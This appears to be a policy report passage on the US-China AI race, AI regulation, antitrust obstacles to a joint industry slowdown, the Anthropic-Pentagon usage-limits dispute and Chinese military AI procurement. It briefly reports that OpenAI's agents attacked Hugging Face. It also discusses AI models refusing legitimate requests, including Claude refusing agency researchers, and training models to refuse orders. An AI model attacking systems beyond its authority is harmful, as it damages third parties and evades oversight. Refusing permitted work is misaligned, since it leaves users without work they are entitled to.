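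His best evidence about AI itself comes from China, and it supports both sides. Chinese regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months in 2023 while they assessed it, roughly as long as the gap between Chinese and American models today. Once companies knew which documents to submit, most of the leading Chinese models passed within weeks.

### Who warns about China, and how often

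*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and investors use the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on it. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the US government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

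Other companies used the same theme in their submissions. Google wrote that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company, asked officials to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers" to deploying AI rapidly.

Companies used the rivalry with China as an argument against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their actual use was, so the China argument may not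 have been decisive.

Companies have also spent heavily on politics. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, as did Altman personally, according to Transformer. The six companies' gifts made up only about 2.5% of the record $239 million raised, and spending on elections matters more. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that it said would help China. Meta launched two super PACs of its own.

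AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found that one of the most common ways large AI companies influence governments is by spreading the idea that rules stifle innovation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that presenting AI development as a race may also win American companies the patronage of foreign governments. These studies show that companies had the motive and opportunity to influence regulation, but they cannot show how many officials would have opposed it anyway. Officials also had their own reasons to worry about China.

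The warnings also did not always help companies that wanted to avoid regulation. Under Biden, officials who feared that China would beat the US to AGI restricted exports of advanced chips, which cost Nvidia far more than any safety rule has cost an American model developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the controls, as did researchers and officials with ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is concerned with global catastrophes and has close links to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

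David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, used the same rivalry to argue for less control of both models and chips. He warned that regulation would lose America its lead of three to six months, yet he wanted Nvidia to sell China all but its newest chips. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds these positions hard to reconcile. Sacks defended the sales by arguing that America wins if the world, including China, depends on its technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by contrast, played down the race. "Does it really matter who gets there first?" he asked in 2025, and said he didn't think so.

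### What governments did

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, so rivalry does not always stop regulation. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public must file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. But competition softened the rules. The first draft would have required a licence for every service and made companies guarantee that their output was true. The government dropped both requirements because, Abiri argues, it wanted the industry to grow.

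The Communist Party kept the rules that protect its control of information. Those rules cover accidents and weapons much less, and they do not apply to systems that companies and institutes build for purposes other than serving the public. China therefore shows that a government can regulate AI companies during a race when it cares enough about the danger, but this is not evidence that China regulates the dangers that worry Abiri most.

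Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models against theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. American companies must comply if they offer these models in the EU.

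Competition also affected the Act. A week before those powers began, an amending law postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. Regulating the most advanced models is also easier for Europe because it builds few of them.

American states have legislated despite the warnings about China. A year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not prescribe safety tests, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Illinois has mostly regulated uses of AI, banning AI from providing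 therapy and forbidding employers to use AI that discriminates against workers or applicants. New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027.

The race argument has been more successful in Washington. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order requiring developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which a technology trade group called "important in the race against China". The argument did not persuade Senate Republicans, who joined Democrats in removing the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

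Trump did not replace Biden's order with binding safety rules. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The promises also do not limit how fast a company may develop AI. An outside auditor could still have some effect if it published its findings, since customers and investors would see which companies had broken their promises.

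The accord fits Abiri's account of rules becoming voluntary, but by then some companies wanted more regulation than the White House did. Altman had said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. A federal law might also have freed OpenAI from the differing state laws it had complained about in 2025. Still, Abiri's emphasis on corporate pressure does not explain why a president was resisting rules that a leading company said it would accept.

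### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

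A company that slows down alone can lose customers to a better model, then the revenue that pays for its chips, and then the researchers who want to work on the best systems. Its restraint may not make the world safer if a less careful competitor builds the same model a few months later. The competitor it fears most is usually American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. A federal law that bound all of them would remove much of the competitive pressure, whatever China did.

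Companies can slow down on their own for a while. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and slowed its broader work without waiting for other companies, and it did not collapse. But pausing for weeks after a public embarrassment harms a company much less than falling a generation behind would.

Amodei's position shows how the argument has changed. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. He argued that AI was beginning to speed up AI development, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate.

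Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to their systems and training, similar to what employees have. The companies would then coordinate the pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei that day.

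Meta did not join them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had written in August that the United States should "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. On 15 September he suggested that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay supports the view that companies can act alone. But Meta's absence also shows the limits of a voluntary pact, because any large developer that stays outside it can use the time to catch up.

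Amodei's essay also called for slowing Chinese progress and widening the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware. A Hindustan Times editorial, *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying*, explains that the closer China gets to the frontier, the harder it will be for America to slow its own research. China's state media concluded that the proposal was a response to Chinese competition. *China Daily* remarked that a safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global". Beijing has little reason to slow down under a plan that makes American restraint depend on holding China back.

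The race argument causes similar difficulties inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening words about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

### Competition law and a joint slowdown

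A joint slowdown by AI companies may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a promise to develop AI more slowly as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

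A close precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices. The defendants settled without admitting guilt and promised not to conspire in this way. Unlike the AI companies, the carmakers were accused of slowing down work that would have protected the public. But good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, because low bids would lead to careless work. The court rejected this argument, saying that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

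On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private agreements (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

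The subscribers may find an agreement hard to prove. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and having an outside evaluator does not reduce what a company sells. The complaint also relies on the July statement, but competitors are generally free to jointly ask the government for rules that would restrict them all. The lawsuit can still discourage cooperation, because companies that lose antitrust cases normally pay three times the damage.

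Existing antitrust exemptions help only a little. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of a joint research project against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of the project are liable only for actual damages, not triple. The act could cover shared safety research, but it does not generally protect a promise to hold back research outside the project, which a slowdown would require.

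Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it would not necessarily have to take part in them. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. He is right about outside evaluators, because each company can admit them by itself, but a shared limit on the pace of development is legally much riskier.

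The president could already use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to let AI companies agree to slow down together. The act lets the government approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it for AI would require the president to accept that the technology is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, and Trump has called that danger a hoax.

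## Who decides how the American military may use commercial AI?

The Trump administration has mostly resisted rules that would limit AI companies, but in 2026 it fought Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to place on government use of its model, Claude. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on condition that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon refused to keep the condition and banned the company from its contracts. Separating was difficult for both sides because the American military depends on AI that it does not make.

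### Why the Pentagon buys its AI

Government money helped create the internet, satellite navigation and the early chip industry during the Cold War, but companies pay for most of the work on AI. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, reports that large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion, which also had to cover new aircraft, ships and missiles. A model built by the military would also soon be out of date, since companies release better ones every few months.

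Normal procurement rules suit AI badly because they usually require officials to describe in advance what they want, and neither they nor the seller may know what a model will be able to do a year later. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, and preferred quick, flexible agreements whose terms they could negotiate.

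Bowne, a military lawyer, recommends a kind of contract called an "other transaction", which Congress has exempted from most procurement law. The Pentagon can use one to pay for a prototype, change the work as the project proceeds and then order the finished product without a new competition. In June and July 2025 it signed such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI), each worth up to $200 million.

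Flexible terms also help the supplier, because a company that can negotiate the price and ownership of its software can also negotiate what the military may do with it.

### From Project Maven to "patriotic tech"

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage, because analysts could not watch all the video the drones sent back. Google supplied some of the software. After journalists reported this in 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

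Companies have since become much more willing to work with the military. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Several large technology companies now work openly on Maven, according to Bego. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its three million staff.

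Companies that used to present themselves as neutral and global now say they are defending the United States and its allies, a trend Bego calls "patriotic tech". Palantir declared in 2026 that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt", and executives from several technology companies have joined the army as officers. Bego attributes the change to high military spending, the prestige of the work, a more dangerous world and government appeals to patriotism.

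Investors have moved in the same direction. Defence technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Private investment in defence as a whole passed $48 billion that year. Between 2018 and 2022, the Pentagon also signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies.

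Still, $48 billion is only about a sixth of what the large technology companies spent on infrastructure in the same year. They want the Pentagon's business, but unlike a shipyard or a missile maker, most of them could survive without it.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had more freedom than ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

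Officials did not treat these limits as a danger at first. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the remaining restrictions unacceptable. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

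Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence contracts on security grounds. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential, to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

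Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

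The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March and was based on two laws. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which can change the laws they fight under, but they did not elect Amodei. If every supplier could add its own conditions, officers would have to track which company's software allowed which lawful operation, and a company might tighten its conditions during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote the only outside brief on the government's side of the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but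 that it creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that military missions depend on.

The Pentagon also fears that a model will refuse a legitimate request during an operation, as language models sometimes do when a request resembles ones their makers trained them to reject. If a model did this while helping a ship defend itself against missiles, sailors could die. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion in the case, called the failure of an operation for such a reason a "deeply sobering prospect".

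The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses does not show that it was planning either of the two uses Anthropic refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, a contract forbidding these uses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and its strongest remaining reason to oppose one was the principle that a supplier should not be able to forbid them.

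Michael has since described the limits more broadly. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such a ban would be a much better reason to drop the company, since most of the Pentagon's suppliers help make weapons. However, only the two limits appear in the court record by the end of the negotiations, so Michael may have been describing terms that Anthropic had already offered to give up.

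### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic did not claim a right to approve operations. His argument about weapons was that Claude is not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that its maker is well placed to know this. An aircraft company does not take away the air force's authority by stating how much weight a wing can bear. Jensen and colleagues got inconsistent advice on escalation from models, which also points to unreliability, although they did not test targeting. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, so this limit could lapse once the tests showed that the model was reliable enough.

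Anthropic wanted a limit on surveillance because it feared that "all lawful uses" would include things that most Americans would regard as mass surveillance. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone. The fear is reasonable, but the Pentagon's argument about democracy is strongest here, because updating old laws is the job of Congress and the courts.

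Anthropic argues that Congress wrote these laws to deal with hostile suppliers. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains would expose military systems to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Michael tried to fit Anthropic into this category in a four-page memorandum, in which he called the company a "hostile party" that might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war.

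Lin's order rejects that claim on the facts. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. According to Anthropic, they then argued that the company could tamper with each new version before delivering it (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Every AI supplier could do that, so the government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic is that it distrusts the company.

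### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and did so on 9 March. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

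Lin, who heard the case under the 2010 law in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her best evidence was that officials had threatened to compel the company to supply them and had kept negotiating after the ban, which they would hardly have done if they really feared sabotage. They were also discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, but she struck down the designation under the 2010 law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

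The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the 2018 law, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

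On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, held that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable and that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so it did not matter that Anthropic meant no harm. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The Pentagon had failed to give the required advance notice, but the majority considered this harmless.

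The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The objection was a comment an unnamed executive made to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation. On this fuller account, the episodes are weak evidence that Claude would fail in battle, but they count for more under the majority's approach because the judges asked only whether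 Hegseth's fear was reasonable.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She read the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent, as the 2010 law does, and would have held that the Pentagon had misused it. At the hearing in May she said that "for the life of me" she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", Law & Crime reported. Her reading has some support, because the 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. The majority could point to the words "any person", which are broader than "adversary".

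The majority's reading also affects every other company that sells a language model, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Mondaq warns that ordinary training, safety measures and limits on use can now count as manipulation if they might deny the government something it needs. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full appeals court, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also said the court had given an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations receive.

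On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's petition for a rehearing by the full court, saying that the case raises no legal question important enough to warrant one (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018. On 2 December the court declined to reconsider a ruling for the government on fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). That decision is a poor guide to Anthropic's chances, because four judges said that new disclosures had overtaken the facts of the deportation case. The court had announced no decision on the petition by 3 December.

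For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts but cannot order its contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. A missile maker, for example, may still use Claude to run its payroll. The exclusion also applies one contract at a time, and by mid-October the Pentagon had not published the formal order it needs to enforce the exclusion widely, according to Steptoe.

### What the other companies accepted

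OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. According to the extracts it published, the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run its own safety filters and provide the models only through cloud servers, which would make it difficult to build them into a weapon.

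These terms sound similar to Anthropic's, but they mostly commit the Pentagon to rules it already has, some of which it can rewrite. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the main restraint on them is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because his company had just lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor.

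According to press reports in February, xAI accepted all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems, with no published exceptions. Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. Its contract reportedly includes a statement that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations. Neither contract is public, so outsiders cannot check these reports against the text.

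All the companies except xAI expressed some reservations about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but only Anthropic insisted on limits that would apply even if the law or the Pentagon's own policy allowed the use.

### Can a supplier act as a brake?

Anthropic could not have enforced its contractual limits, because it cannot see how the military uses Claude. It would have had to rely on the Pentagon's honesty or on a whistleblower. A supplier could set a stronger limit by training a model to refuse certain orders, because the limit would apply at the moment of use. But the model might also refuse legitimate orders, which would justify the judges' worry about software failing in battle.

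The limits also left out most of the ways AI could make a crisis more dangerous, so even a contract that the Pentagon followed exactly would have done little to slow down a war. Anthropic allowed offensive hacking and intelligence analysis, and its terms did not forbid Claude from recommending targets to a human officer. The Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Claude may also have played a part in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

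Competition further weakens companies' ability to limit how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. As with Maven in 2018, one company's refusal mainly affected who got the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but this time they did not persuade their employers to withdraw.

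Still, a refusal can cause delay. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and officials kept seeking access to Mythos while government lawyers defended the ban. A company has some bargaining power while its model is clearly better than the alternatives, but such leads usually last only months. It also needs enough other customers to take the risk, which a defence start-up that depends on Pentagon contracts does not have. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most any company has raised in a listing.

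The appeals ruling will make other companies more cautious. The National Law Review points out that the Pentagon could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Bego worries that as companies and the military come to rely on each other, each will push the other to drop safeguards or deploy AI too soon.

Limits that applied to every supplier would avoid the problem of competition. If the companies agreed on these limits among themselves, they could face the same antitrust claims as for a joint slowdown. Congress could write the limits into law, which would also answer the objection that unelected executives should not make such decisions. Without a law, the decision rests with the Pentagon, whose internal checks have been weak. Bot Mutiny reports that congressional auditors found the Pentagon's council on responsible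 AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that the department had filled only three of ten responsible AI posts by February 2026.

### What other governments can infer

Chinese officials have good reason to ignore the usage policies of American AI companies. They cannot see the contracts, and they have watched Washington try to punish a company for insisting on two limits. They have also seen Hegseth threaten to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Washington justifies its broad chip controls partly by saying that Beijing can call on any Chinese company to serve the military, and Hegseth's threat claimed a similar power over an American one. Customers in other countries may also conclude that Washington can override American companies' commitments. Bego mentions the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his email and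 other cloud services after the United States imposed sanctions on the court.

The dispute also contains evidence that the government cannot give American companies orders at will. Anthropic sued the government, won in one court and later sold shares to the public while an official was still calling it a security risk on television. If the government had that power, it would not have had to defend the ban in court. Foreign observers can conclude that American companies have some independence, but that this independence protects a company's right to refuse more than it limits what the military does.

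Beijing can learn less about the Pentagon's intentions. The Pentagon's insistence on all lawful uses is consistent with a plan to build weapons that choose their own targets, but also with its stated view that no supplier should have a veto. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general, and a cautious Chinese planner will probably treat that as better evidence of those intentions than Parnell's assurance. The Pentagon turned down a chance to write that assurance into a contract, though a contract would have been weak reassurance because it could have changed suppliers without telling Beijing.

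## How does the Chinese military get AI from private companies?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is no better placed than the Pentagon to build the best AI models itself. China's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The public record mostly shows the PLA trying to buy AI, companies wanting to sell it, and models that the PLA can download without permission. This differs from the description American officials often give, that these companies are at the PLA's command under a policy called military-civil fusion.

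### The policy and the law

Military-civil fusion joins civilian and military research, industry and procurement. It grew out of a policy in the opposite direction from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made the policy a pillar of his defence programme. According to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, Beijing wants the army to draw on the civilian economy's technology and money, and wants civilian firms to compete with the state-owned groups that have long dominated arms production.

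The Communist Party directs the policy through a central commission for military-civil development, set up in January 2017 under Xi. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry and, through a subordinate agency, the arms industry. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, controls what the PLA buys. Provinces and cities add subsidies, investment funds and industrial parks. Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, for unclear reasons, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the policy's goals.

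American officials often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in a war or similar emergency. Neither law requires an ordinary software company to work for the army in peacetime. In 2018 the national legislature added a law on military-civil fusion to its five-year legislative plan, but did not pass one in that term.

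Chinese companies have other reasons to cooperate with the military. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest at the time, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Executives who remember this may expect the government to punish their companies if they refuse to work with the army.

Still, private firms have found military work hard to get. They need secrecy and quality clearances that small companies struggle to obtain, and Beijing continues to shield state-owned groups from competition, especially over major weapons. It has spent a decade on reforms to bring private companies into the market, which would hardly have been necessary if military-civil fusion compelled them to work with the armed forces. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*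 therefore overstates the policy in saying that it "mandates" such cooperation.

### What the contracts show

McFaul and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices by keyword search and with the help of language models, and they counted anything that supported AI or autonomous machines as AI-related, from image recognition to drone simulators. In the notices, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 of them won at least one contract.

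The researchers then looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. The table's first two figures for state-owned companies were calculated from other numbers in the study.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average value |
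|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, but state-owned companies took about 63% of the disclosed money. Eleven of the 15 most successful organisations were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. They included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which together with its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned electronics group CETC, which won 90. iFlytek Digital, which has close links to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor to win 20 or more. Its contracts included one for a translation system and one for decision-support software.

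Some of the civilian suppliers do clearly military work. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Tsinghua University, better known abroad for its AI research, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, perhaps to test how well they aim.

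Tengden also shows that companies described as private can have ties to the state. Its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned group, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden state ties.

The notices leave out classified contracts, so they can't show how much AI the PLA buys. Those that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny share of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA published about a fifth more notices between May and December 2024 than in the same months of 2023, but part of the increase may be because it disclosed more of its purchases.

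Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned companies won 63%. The researchers think this challenges the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. But the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice, and each notice names only the three strongest bidders, so most losing bidders are missing.

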